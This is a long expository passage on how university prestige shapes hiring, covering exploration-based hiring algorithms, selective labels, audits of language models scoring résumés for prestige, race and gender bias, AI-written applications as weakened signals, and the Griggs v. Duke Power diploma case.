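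The data cover 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019. They leave out everyone who applied through campus recruiting, which is how the elite firms in Rivera's study hired most of their new professionals. The remaining applicants used the firm's website, and more than two-thirds of them had an advanced degree.

### How the models describe a university

The models used 106 features. The education features covered the type and number of degrees, the main subject and the region of the world where the applicant had studied. The work features covered the number of previous jobs, internships, and experience at another Fortune 500 company, in finance, in the service sector or in a quantitative role such as programming. The models also used employee referrals, military service, the job applied for, race, ethnicity and gender.

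The models used four yes-or-no variables instead of university names, according to the appendix to the working paper, *Hiring as Exploration* (2020). Three were based on rankings by *US News*. "US Top 25" applied to 13% of applicants and "US Top 50" to 27%. "International Elite" applied to the 9% who had attended a university outside the United States that ranked in the top 50 of its own country, such as Oxford or Tsinghua. The fourth variable recorded attendance at a community college. A Harvard degree was therefore coded the same as one from the 25th-ranked university, and a degree from the 51st-ranked university the same as one from an obscure four-year college.

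The researchers do not report how much weight either model gave any of these variables. They show only how a top-50 degree related to one model's assessment of applicants in different racial groups, with Asian applicants gaining least from having one. The study therefore can't show whether an elite degree predicted success at this firm. It is useful here for how it deals with applicants about whom a firm knows little.

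### Applicants without an interview result

The firm has no interview results for the 95% of applicants it rejected on paper. This problem, known as selective labels, also occurs in other fields. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until the trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that researchers have to evaluate a new system with data from the decision process they hope to improve.

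The data alone put only wide bounds on a model's success rate. In a hypothetical example, a model selects 100 applicants, of whom recruiters had interviewed 20 and the firm had hired five. The model's success rate could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the other 80 would have passed, to 85%, if all of them would have. A researcher can arrive at a single figure, 25%, only by assuming that the 80 would have passed at the same rate as the 20.

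Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that even a wide range of possible values can be enough to answer some questions. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, one can sometimes construct an algorithm that is more accurate than the current one for both of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Getting a single estimate requires assuming that people with known outcomes are no better or worse than others with the same recorded characteristics, and that every kind of person had some chance of being selected.

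The second assumption fails if recruiters never interview graduates of certain colleges, because no reweighting can then supply the missing results. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often don't work even when the data contain everything the decision-makers saw. They suggest filling some of the gaps using cases on which experts consistently agree. This could be sensible when doctors make diagnoses, but it is risky when recruiters judge university names. If all recruiters reject graduates of obscure colleges, their agreement may reflect a shared prejudice, and Cowgill's theory implies that a model can correct it only where recruiters are inconsistent.

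### The supervised model and the bonus for uncertainty

The conventional model is an example of supervised learning, which means that it learns from past cases with known outcomes. It estimates an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed as

chance = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), where *s* = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>106</sub>*x*<sub>106</sub>

Each *x* is a feature and each *b* its weight. This is a logistic regression, or logit, which Li and colleagues fitted with the lasso to set unhelpful weights to zero. They trained it on the 2,617 applicants from 2016 and 2017 whom the firm had interviewed. Unlike the developers in Cowgill's experiment, they did not count applicants rejected without an interview as failures.

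The model was only moderately accurate. Given two interviewed candidates, one whom the firm had hired and one whom it had not, it ranked the hired one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar model, trained to predict which applicants recruiters would interview, ranked the interviewed applicant above the one not interviewed 77% of the time. Part of the gap probably arises because interviewed candidates are more alike than applicants in general.

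The exploring model is an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) model. It starts with the same predicted chance and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × √((*x* − *x̄*)′ *V*<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − *x̄*))

Here *x* is the applicant's list of features, *x̄* is the average list, and *V* measures how much the features vary among people in the training data. The bonus is large for applicants who differ from the average in ways that few earlier candidates did. The multiplier of 1.96 is standard for a 95% confidence interval, so the model ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances.

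Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm has interviewed 2,500 people and the algorithm's only feature is which of two profiles each person has. The familiar profile is an elite degree and an internship at a bank, and the rare one is a community college followed by a local university. The square root in the formula then reduces to √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)), where *n* is the number of people interviewed and *p* is the share of them with the applicant's profile.

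| Profile | Interviewed | Hired | Predicted chance | Bonus (points) | UCB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar elite | 2,400 | 240 | 10% | 0.8 | 10.8% |
| Rare | 100 | 10 | 10% | 19.2 | 29.2% |

The supervised model would rate the two profiles equally, but the UCB model would select people with the rare profile for interviews first. If the firm hired 20 of the next 100 people with that profile, their predicted chance would rise to 15%, and the supervised model would rank them higher too. If it hired only 4% of them, the UCB model would still keep selecting them for about 540 interviews, because the bonus shrinks slowly. The firm would then have made about 32 fewer hires than if it had interviewed people with the familiar profile instead.

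The supervised model has the opposite weakness. If it initially estimated a 9% chance for the rare profile, and there were always enough elite applicants to fill the interviews, it would never select anyone with the rare profile again, whether their true chance was 4% or 20%.

### Who would get an interview

The researchers applied both models to the 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019, letting each select as many people as the recruiters had. After every 100 applicants, they retrained the models on whatever new results were available.

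| | All applicants | Chosen by recruiters | Chosen by supervised model | Chosen by UCB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| White | 29% | 34% | 40% | 33% |
| Asian | 58% | 57% | 56% | 43% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired, or estimated to be hired, if interviewed | – | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models seem to choose people with a much better chance of being hired, but they have opposite effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. The supervised model cuts their share of interviews by more than half, a clear case of adverse impact. The UCB model raises their share of interviews to nearly twice their share of applications, although its developers set no target for diversity. It gives Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger exploration bonuses on average, partly because few earlier candidates shared their race or ethnicity and partly because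 of other features correlated with it. The difference between 32% and 27% could be due to chance.

### Three ways to estimate the missing results

The recruiters' 10% comes from a count, but the models' figures are estimates because the firm did not interview everyone the models selected. Li and colleagues checked the models in three ways.

In the first comparison, they ranked only the 2,275 people whom the firm interviewed in the later period, using each model's score and a score that imitated the recruiters' preferences. Among candidates whom only the supervised model placed in the top half, the firm had hired 16.7%, compared with 7.5% of those whom only the recruiters' score placed there. For the UCB model, the figures were 16.6% and 6.3%. This method requires no guesses about missing results, but it may be unfair to the recruiters, because a comparison of people they chose to interview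 doesn't show how good they are at rejecting hopeless applicants.

The second method produced the headline figures of 32% and 27%. It gives more weight to interviewed candidates who resemble the applicants that recruiters usually rejected. If recruiters interview one in 20 applicants of some kind, each one they interviewed stands for 20 people. For example, suppose a model selects 100 applicants of a kind that recruiters interview 20% of the time and 100 of a kind that they interview 5% of the time. The firm hired four of the 20 it interviewed from the first group and two of the five from the second. The estimate is then

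(4 × 5 + 2 × 20) / 200 = 30%

If the firm had hired only one of those five people, the estimate would fall to 20%. The results can therefore depend heavily on the few people recruiters interviewed against their usual habits. The researchers report that every applicant the models selected had some chance of an interview, and that these chances did not cluster near zero.

This method also assumes that the data included everything important that recruiters saw. But the data left out university names, so the models, unlike the recruiters, could not distinguish Wisconsin from Michigan. If recruiters used the names well, the unranked graduates they interviewed would be better than the ones they rejected, and the estimates for the models would be too high. The researchers reply that adding more detail to their existing variables did not make the model more accurate.

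The third method relies on the firm's random assignment of résumés to recruiters, some of whom were far more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot promise that the data missed, the strictest ones should have ended up with the best candidates. They did not, which supports the assumption behind the second method. The researchers then looked at marginal candidates, who got an interview only because their résumé went to a lenient recruiter. This step assumes that strict and lenient recruiters rank applicants in roughly the same order. The scores the two groups would give the same applicant had a correlation of 0.69.

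Among marginal candidates, the firm hired 8.5% of those with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. For the supervised model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. The margin of error on each difference, calculated from the reported standard errors, is between five and six percentage points, so neither difference is distinguishable from zero. For offers instead of hires, the differences are larger, at six or seven points, but so is the margin of error, at about eight. This method therefore gives only weak support to the claim that the models choose better people. It doesn't contradict the larger estimates, because marginal candidates are a different group from the models' top choices.

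### Hiding race and gender

Scoring applicants by race may be illegal, so the researchers also trained a UCB model without race, ethnicity or gender. It still used related features, such as the region where an applicant had studied. The Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24% to 14%, still higher than under the recruiters. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, and the White share fell from 33% to 23%. The estimated hiring rate dropped slightly.

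The original model had given Asian applicants small bonuses because being Asian was common in the data. Without race as an input, their less common degrees and jobs made them stand out. Removing race also made the model value a top-50 degree equally for everyone, which helped Asian applicants, for whom the original model had valued it least. The original model's unequal weighting of the degree is a case of differential prediction, with the firm's hiring decision as the criterion. The data can't show whether the degree was weaker evidence of skill for Asian applicants or interviewers gave them less credit for it.

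The researchers also tested a quota. They required the supervised model to choose applicants from each group in proportion to the group's share of applications, and the estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. Because applications arrived continuously, the model had to select about one Black or Hispanic applicant in every 100 applications, whether that batch contained several strong ones or none. The UCB model could vary the number from batch to batch.

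### Hires, ratings and promotions

Both models predict whether the firm would hire someone, which still depends on the firm's own judgement. Its interviews were more systematic than those at the law firms Rivera studied. Candidates solved business or statistical problems, and a hiring team graded them on a fixed list of criteria, including technical skill and "cultural fit". But exploration cannot correct a bias among the interviewers. If they favour graduates of famous universities, the UCB model will select more people from other universities for interviews, the interviewers will reject them, and the model will lower its estimate of such applicants' chances.

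A hire also depends on the candidate accepting the offer. The firm made offers to 19% of the people it interviewed and hired 10%, so just over half of its offers were accepted. Eastwood, in *Exploration-based algorithms can improve hiring quality and diversity*, reports Li's view that the model could steer firms away from candidates with competing offers, such as MBA graduates of high-profile programmes. For example, if 30% of these graduates would get an offer and 40% of those would accept, 12% would be hired. If 20% of other candidates would get an offer and 80% of those would accept, 16% would be hired. A model trained on hires would then prefer the other candidates, even though the interviewers preferred the MBA graduates. This would save the firm interviews, but the graduates' lower score would not be evidence that they were less skilled. The contrast between the supervised and UCB models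 remained when the researchers trained them on offers instead, with a Black and Hispanic share of under 2% for the supervised model and about 15% for the UCB model.

The firm had too few performance ratings to train a model on, so the researchers could only check whether the scores were related to later success among 233 people it had hired, 180 of whom had a mid-year rating. Candidates recruiters would have been most likely to choose were less likely to get the top rating. Higher UCB scores went with more promotions but not with better ratings, and the supervised model's scores were not clearly related to either. When the researchers trained the models on offers, higher scores went with better ratings but not with more promotions.

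These results depend on only about 23 employees who got the top rating (roughly 13%) and 19 who were promoted (roughly 8%). All the employees had passed the recruiters' screening and the interviews, so the range restriction is severe. The findings give no sign that recruiters were sacrificing easy hires to find better workers, but they are too limited to show that either model would improve performance.

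### The limits of past data

The researchers tested the models on past hiring decisions, so no applicant got an interview because of a model. A model could learn only about applicants it selected whom the recruiters had also interviewed. In the researchers' example, a UCB model selects 50 theatre majors, but the firm had interviewed only five of them. The model can learn about theatre majors only from those five, and if the recruiters had picked the five best, it will overestimate the rest.

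Neither model showed signs of learning during the 16-month test. The UCB model's choices therefore mostly reflect its initial bonuses, and the study shows little about whether exploration leads to better decisions later, which is its main promised benefit. To examine that benefit, the researchers simulated a year in which Black applicants' chances of being hired rose steadily until the firm would have hired all of them. The UCB model detected the change much sooner than the supervised model, which had been selecting hardly any Black applicants. When the improving group was Asian or White, the supervised model learned much faster because it was already selecting many of them. In simulations where Black or Hispanic applicants' chances fell, the UCB model cut their share but still selected a few for interviews. The simulated changes were far larger than a real firm would see in a year.

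### Exploring an untested credential

Li told Eastwood that "no one thinks that there aren't talented people outside the Ivy League" and that the difficulty is finding them. Exploration could help a firm discover whether graduates of a university it has ignored would pass its interviews. But learning about a single university is slow. If a firm interviews 50 graduates of one university and hires five, the true hiring rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. A small college may not send the firm 50 applicants in a decade, so a model has to group it with others, and the conclusions then apply to the group.

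The way developers code universities also determines what a model can explore. The models in this study had only the four variables for standing and the region, so they could not explore any particular college. The bonus also does not automatically favour people without elite degrees. Only 13% of applicants had a top-25 degree. If the same was true of the people interviewed, the rarity of that feature, taken alone, would have given graduates of top-25 universities a bonus nearly seven times as large as anyone else's. A firm that wants to test its assumptions about ordinary universities would do better to reserve interviews for their graduates.

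Exploration takes up employees' time because it requires more interviews per hire than the supervised model does. At the estimated rates, the firm would need about 370 interviews to make 100 hires with the UCB model and 313 with the supervised one, both far fewer than the 1,000 it needs with its recruiters. Some applicants with better predicted chances also lose an interview to someone from a less familiar background, and some of those invited prepare for an interview they are unlikely to pass. Many of the benefits go to later applicants with the same background and to rival firms that notice whom the first firm has hired.

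A firm that counts only its own immediate gains will therefore explore too little. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model a labour market of short-sighted firms and find that the firms can underestimate a minority indefinitely, because they rarely hire its members and so never correct the mistake. Even a slight imbalance in group size often leads to this result. Komiyama and Noda propose either a subsidy or a version of the Rooney Rule, which requires American football teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. A subsidy would shift some of the cost from the firm to whoever funds it, while an interview rule would leave the cost with employers. They conclude that such measures can be temporary, because firms need them only until they have enough data. The same reasoning could apply to graduates of universities that employers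 have rarely hired from, provided that the firms then measure how well those graduates do the job.

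## Language models that read résumés

The software company in Cowgill's experiment and the Fortune 500 firm both had years of hiring records to train a model on. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can score a résumé without such records. The employer supplies a job description, a résumé and instructions, and the model returns a score or picks one of two candidates. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies use these models without adapting them, though business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to get.

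### A preference learned from text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Articles that mention MIT often mention inventions, start-ups and prizes, so the name makes words of praise more probable. When an employer asks for a score, the model predicts the number in the same way it predicts a word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to give a résumé 7 or 8 out of 10. If replacing an obscure university with MIT raises the chance of an 8 from 50% to 66%, the average score rises by 0.16 points, even though the model has no data on who was hired or who did well. Later training, in which developers reward some answers over others, can weaken or strengthen this preference.

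Some of what people write about a university, such as how many applicants it rejects, is useful evidence. But writers pay most attention to graduates with unusual careers. A large state university may produce more good analysts than MIT, but hardly anyone writes about good analysts.

In *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, Ranjan and Gupta (2024) found an early sign that language models associate elite universities with jobs at large technology companies. They asked GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet to invent 432 employees of Microsoft, Meta and Google, from software engineers to vice-presidents, and say where each had studied. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Harvard came up 72.45 times per 100 invented people. The figure was 8.56% for the companies' real employees in those roles, according to LinkedIn.

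The 72.45% counts mentions of universities, so an invented person with degrees from both Stanford and Harvard counts twice, which is how GPT-3.5 reached 116.67%. The invented and real employees also differ in seniority. A third of the invented people were senior managers, whereas most real employees are in junior roles, where graduates of the four universities are less common. LinkedIn's figures were 7% for junior roles, 17% for middle managers and 23% for senior managers. Weighting the three levels equally, as among the invented employees, gives about 15% and reduces the gap from more than eightfold to less than fivefold. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) later cited the 8.56% as a share of "real enrolment", but the figure describes people who worked at three companies.

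Even the corrected gap doesn't show that the models would score Stanford graduates higher. If 3% of a company's engineers went to Stanford and no other university had more than 2%, a model that always gave the most likely answer would list Stanford for every engineer it invented, even if it had learned the true shares. Ranjan and Gupta blamed the training data but did not test that explanation, and newer models have since replaced all three.

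### Tests that change the education section

A more direct test is to change the university on a résumé and nothing else. Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, did this with 400 pairs of real résumés and job descriptions from 40 occupations. They varied the applicant's name and university to produce 32,000 combinations, and had 12 models rate from 1 to 10 how well each résumé matched the job. The universities were four Ivy League universities, four historically Black colleges, four women's colleges and four lesser-known public universities, such as Eastern Michigan.

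The researchers concluded that bias over education "remains significant" even though newer models had largely stopped responding to race and gender. In Meta's Llama 3.1, education affected the scores in 40% of occupations, up from 20% in the previous version. But the average effects were tiny. Llama 3.1 scored graduates of Black and women's colleges within 0.04 points of Ivy League graduates. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the largest difference was 0.01 points, in favour of women's colleges. These are averages over groups of occupations, so larger effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The biggest difference, 0.46 points in favour of Black colleges, came from the first Llama model, which was barely better than chance at telling matching résumés from non-matching ones.

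These figures are weak evidence about prestige in general. Women's colleges such as Wellesley are selective themselves, and the tables of effects leave out the lesser-known universities, which would have made the most useful comparison. The researchers also told the models to consider "educational background", so a model that reacted to the university may have been following instructions. All 12 models are now out of date.

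*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave to each part of a profile. The researchers work for Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers that was using this model. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers from every combination of a set of characteristics, and paired each with 16 project descriptions. For each pair, the model estimated on a ten-point scale how likely the client was to hire the freelancer. Because the characteristics varied independently, a simple regression could separate their effects.

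Gemini 2.0 Flash scored freelancers 2.25 points lower if they had too little experience and 1.2 points lower if they had no record on the platform. Freelancers with a bachelor's degree scored 0.06 points lower than those with a master's, and those who had worked for a large company scored 0.04 points higher than those who had worked for a small one. The study did not vary the university, and an employer's size is only loosely related to its fame. When the model ranked profiles side by side, it relied more on personal characteristics, which the researchers define to include education. Scoring applicants one at a time may therefore hide preferences that appear when an employer asks for a ranking. Newer models have also superseded Gemini 2.0 Flash.

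Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache did vary the university. They used four small or older models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B), all far behind the strongest models of late 2026. Their 30 scenarios covered five tasks. Only one, recruiting research scientists, involved hiring. The others were graduate admissions, business loans, health research grants and policy proposals for a development agency.

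In the first experiment, candidates from MIT scored 0.30 points higher out of 10 than otherwise identical candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. This gap could reflect the country as much as the university, so a second experiment added a prestigious university in Mexico and an obscure one in the United States. Across all five tasks, prestige raised scores by 0.19 points and a US location raised them by 0.13. In the hiring task alone, prestige raised scores by 0.16 points (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.29) and a US location by 0.19. The paper presents prestige as the stronger influence, but scores for the Mexican university and the obscure American one did not clearly differ when compared directly.

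A third experiment compared candidates who had published in *Nature* with candidates who had published in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a little-known journal whose editor-in-chief is Leyva-Vázquez. Publishing in *Nature* added 1.94 points, nearly six times as much as MIT. This result doesn't isolate the effect of prestige, because a paper in *Nature* is also direct evidence of research ability, and a model might reasonably give less weight to a specialized journal when a candidate applies for work in another field.

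| Study | Change in the application | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Iso and colleagues, GPT-4o | Women's college instead of Ivy League | 0 to +0.01 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Too little experience | −2.25 |
| Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, hiring only | Prestigious university instead of obscure one | +0.16 |
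| Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, all tasks | *Nature* instead of little-known journal | +1.94 |

The effect of a university on the models' scores looks small compared with the 0.90 points that employers at the University of Pennsylvania added to their ratings for a prestigious internship. But a small average difference can matter a great deal near a cut-off. In the invented example, MIT raised the average score by only 0.16 points. If the firm interviews everyone with at least 8 points, 66% of the MIT graduates get an interview, compared with 50% of the others. If the cut-off were 7, everyone would get one and the preference would have no effect. An auditor therefore has to check who makes the shortlist as well as the average scores.

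### Pairs with a better candidate

A model that ignores the university may still be bad at recognizing skill. Castleman and colleagues tested this with their constructed pairs of résumés. They took 186 job descriptions from a recruitment site, listed the required and preferred qualifications in each, and had language models write a basic résumé that met exactly the requirements. They then added one to three preferred qualifications to make a better candidate, or removed up to three required ones to make a worse candidate. They also made equally qualified pairs by rewording a résumé and adding names, awards or memberships that suggested the candidate's race and gender.

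The nine models under test could choose the first résumé, choose the second or decline to choose. The researchers' two measures can be called pair accuracy and tie accuracy:

pair accuracy = pairs where the model chose the better candidate / all pairs with a better candidate

tie accuracy = pairs where the model declined to choose / all pairs of equals

Both measures are needed because a model that always declined to choose would have a tie accuracy of 100% and a pair accuracy of zero. Neither measure is a correlation with job performance.

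| Model | Pair accuracy, one qualification apart | Pair accuracy, three apart | Tie accuracy, software engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, choosing the better candidate in 96% of all pairs. Most of its mistakes were refusals to choose, and it picked the worse candidate in about three pairs in 1,000. Llama 3.1 8B picked the worse candidate in almost one pair in five. Llama 3.3 70B did well on pairs of equal candidates mainly because it often declined to choose, even when one candidate was better. Newer models have replaced the leading ones here too, so these figures are a poor guide to what an employer could buy in late 2026.

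The pairs that differed by one qualification are probably closest to real competition for a desirable job, where many applicants look alike. When the researchers repeated the test with real résumés posted on Reddit, pair accuracy fell by nine percentage points on average, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it fell from 97% to 92%.

When résumés signalled race or gender, most models preferred one of two equally qualified candidates more than 10% of the time. Some models' explanations described the candidates as equally qualified but justified the choice by "better formatting", even though the formatting was much the same. Such choices can be arbitrary without favouring any group. For example, GPT-5 chose one candidate in 34% of pairs of equally qualified wind turbine technicians of different genders, but picked men and women equally often. But when awards and memberships made the candidates' race and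 gender explicit, models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of the pairs and members of the other groups in about 24%.

A model's assessment of a résumé also depends on how the employer asks for it. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, after 15 experts had checked the qualifications. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did. When the models compared two résumés, their choice depended partly on which one came first. Castleman and colleagues guarded against this by randomizing the order of the résumés, but an employer who always lists applicants alphabetically or by university would not have that protection.

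### Deciding whether the university counts

Castleman and colleagues left the school's name as a placeholder in the résumés, so their experiment did not test whether models prefer famous universities. To extend it, researchers would first have to classify the name as relevant or irrelevant to the job. In the original method, one candidate is better than another if they have all the other's relevant attributes and at least one more, and two candidates are equal if their relevant attributes are the same.

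Suppose an auditor builds 100 pairs of résumés that differ only in the university, and a model chooses the Harvard graduate in 30 pairs and declines to choose in the other 70. If the auditor has classed the university's name as relevant, the Harvard graduate counts as the better candidate and the model's pair accuracy is only 30%. If the auditor has classed it as irrelevant, the candidates count as equals and the model's tie accuracy is 70%. An employer could raise pair accuracy by making the model favour Harvard more, or raise tie accuracy by making it favour Harvard less.

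The choice matters even more when the graduate of the less famous university has an extra skill. For example, a Harvard graduate who can't use databases and an Eastern Michigan graduate who can might have otherwise identical résumés. If the university's name is irrelevant, the Eastern Michigan graduate is better. If it is relevant, each has an advantage, and the method can't rank them because it has no weights for comparing a name with a skill. Those weights could come only from data on job performance.

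Using a university's name only as a tie-breaker would not keep its influence small. If 100 applicants have equal qualifications and 20 of them went to famous universities, a firm with 20 interviews to offer would give them all to those 20 graduates. Ties are more common when the other information on résumés is weaker.

Even without this dispute, it is hard to write a résumé that is clearly better than another, as one of the researchers' examples shows. The job asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One résumé listed a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models declined to choose. The researchers counted this as a mistake, although the second candidate's experience may have met the requirement.

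### What remains on an anonymous résumé

Some employers remove names and other personal details from résumés before anyone reads them. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this prevents language models from favouring particular groups. They wrote 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore, and made 40 variants of each by adding only a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. This section suggested that the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, a Malay applicant might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque.

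From these additions, the models identified ethnicity with an F1 score of at least 0.92 and gender with at least 0.91. F1 is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash then repeated the task with some of the additions missing.

| Information added to the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | about 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97 | 0.77 |
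| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The models could infer ethnicity from languages alone, but they inferred gender from several weaker clues. Human readers who saw all four kinds of information did about as well.

Tan and colleagues then had 18 models compare each variant with the original résumé, which lacked the extra section. On average, the models chose the most favoured group's variants about 6.5 percentage points more often than the least favoured group's. Chinese men usually did best and Indian applicants worst. When the models scored each résumé out of 100, all 41 versions for a job should have tied for the top score, but on average a group's résumés reached it only about 30% of the time. With so many near-identical applicants, a one-point difference was enough to keep an applicant off the shortlist. Asking the models to explain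 their decisions did not reliably help.

Some activities may be relevant to the job. Membership of a robotics club, for example, suggests technical interests. The researchers doubt that this explains the results, because the same groups did well in all kinds of occupations. A separate test with four models also found a preference for résumés that listed Chinese over versions that differed only in the language listed, although none of the jobs required a particular language. However, the additions were deliberately stereotypical, and real résumés usually contain subtler clues.

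The study is relevant to what happens when an employer deletes a university's name, although it did not vary universities or measure social class. In the earlier example of rowing, the model recovered the university's influence only after retraining. A language model may not need retraining, because it could already have learned from general text that rowing, certain internships and certain postcodes are associated with famous universities. An experiment of the same design could test whether models use those clues to favour graduates of such universities.

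### When a polished application costs nothing

Applicants use language models too. A carefully written application can be a signal in Spence's sense, because someone who understands the job can write a specific one more easily than someone who doesn't. If software writes it for everyone in seconds, that difference in effort disappears, and the application no longer signals who understands the job.

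In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the written proposals that workers send with their bids for short jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 programming jobs between 2021 and mid-2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the details of the job. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation better on this measure raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value such proposals, because workers had put more effort into them and effort predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

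After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal. Among proposals written with the marketplace's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort. The quality of a proposal also stopped predicting whether the worker would finish the job. Meanwhile, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed written proposals from the model. In this simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are widely quoted, but they don't measure what happened on the site. The effect is large partly because the other information employers had, such as a worker's ratings on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.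 Able workers also tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less often when competition shifted to price.

Neither the simulation nor the main findings from the data show employers turning to degrees or famous universities. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), however, reports a shift towards other information after the same site introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, and employers relied more on workers' job histories, which are closer to performance than credentials are.

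New graduates have little work history, so employers may rely more on their universities. Under the formula for a rational employer's weight on reputation, the university's name and the rest of the application each get half the weight if they are equally informative. If AI writing makes the rest only a quarter as precise, the weight on the name rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. Some recruiters told Fortune that they already rely on the name for this reason, but a few accounts can't show how common the practice is. Employers could also respond by giving applicants a supervised work sample test, which would restore the missing information without using the university.

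### Scores and later performance

The résumé tests described so far used invented candidates or did not follow real ones into a job. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used real outcomes for about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs. It compared nine general language models with a model from Eightfold, the hiring software company where the researchers work. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, Eightfold's model ranked the successful one higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models.

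The company's model also selected candidates from different racial groups at more equal rates. Its lowest selection rate for any group was 96% of its highest, compared with 81% or less for the language models. The language models, however, achieved their accuracy without training on the company's hiring records.

"Success" here meant getting an on-site interview, an offer or a job. Eightfold had trained its model on earlier hiring data, so the model could have learned recruiters' preferences, while the language models were given only written instructions. The result is good evidence that Eightfold's model predicts employers' decisions but weak evidence that it identifies better workers.

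None of these résumé studies compares a language model's scores with how well people later did the job. The closest evidence is Galdin and Silbert's finding that a language model's scores of proposals for small programming jobs were related to whether freelancers completed the work. That relation disappeared once applicants could use language models themselves. Vendors of other hiring software have also published little evidence of validity. Castleman and colleagues cite an investigation of 18 companies that sell algorithmic assessments of job applicants, only one of which had published a validation study.

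An employer with good performance records could run such a study cheaply. It could take the original applications of people it hired several years ago, have a language model score each one with the university's name and again with a placeholder, and check which set of scores better predicts their later work. This would not require retraining the model. The employer would first have to remove the applicants' names, because the model's training text might include news of their later careers. Contaminated ratings and range restriction would still be problems, as in other studies of employees.

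## Diploma requirements, hiring software and fairness: from Griggs v. Duke Power to today

Few vendors of hiring software have published evidence that their products predict job performance, but American discrimination law can require employers to produce such evidence. This requirement goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a high school diploma requirement.

### The diploma requirement at Duke Power

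Duke Power's generating station at Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. According to the Court's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the company employed Black workers only in its Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. In 1955 the company began requiring a high school education for new employees in every department except Labor. When it stopped confining Black workers to Labor in 1965, it made the diploma a condition for transferring out. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed.

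In 1960, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

The lower courts found no intention to discriminate and allowed the requirements. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, ruling that Title VII prohibits a practice that excludes Black workers if the employer cannot show that it is related to job performance, whatever the employer intended. Duke Power had never studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted good work. A vice president testified only that the company thought the requirements would improve the workforce in general. The Court said a test must measure how well someone suits the particular job rather than their general ability.

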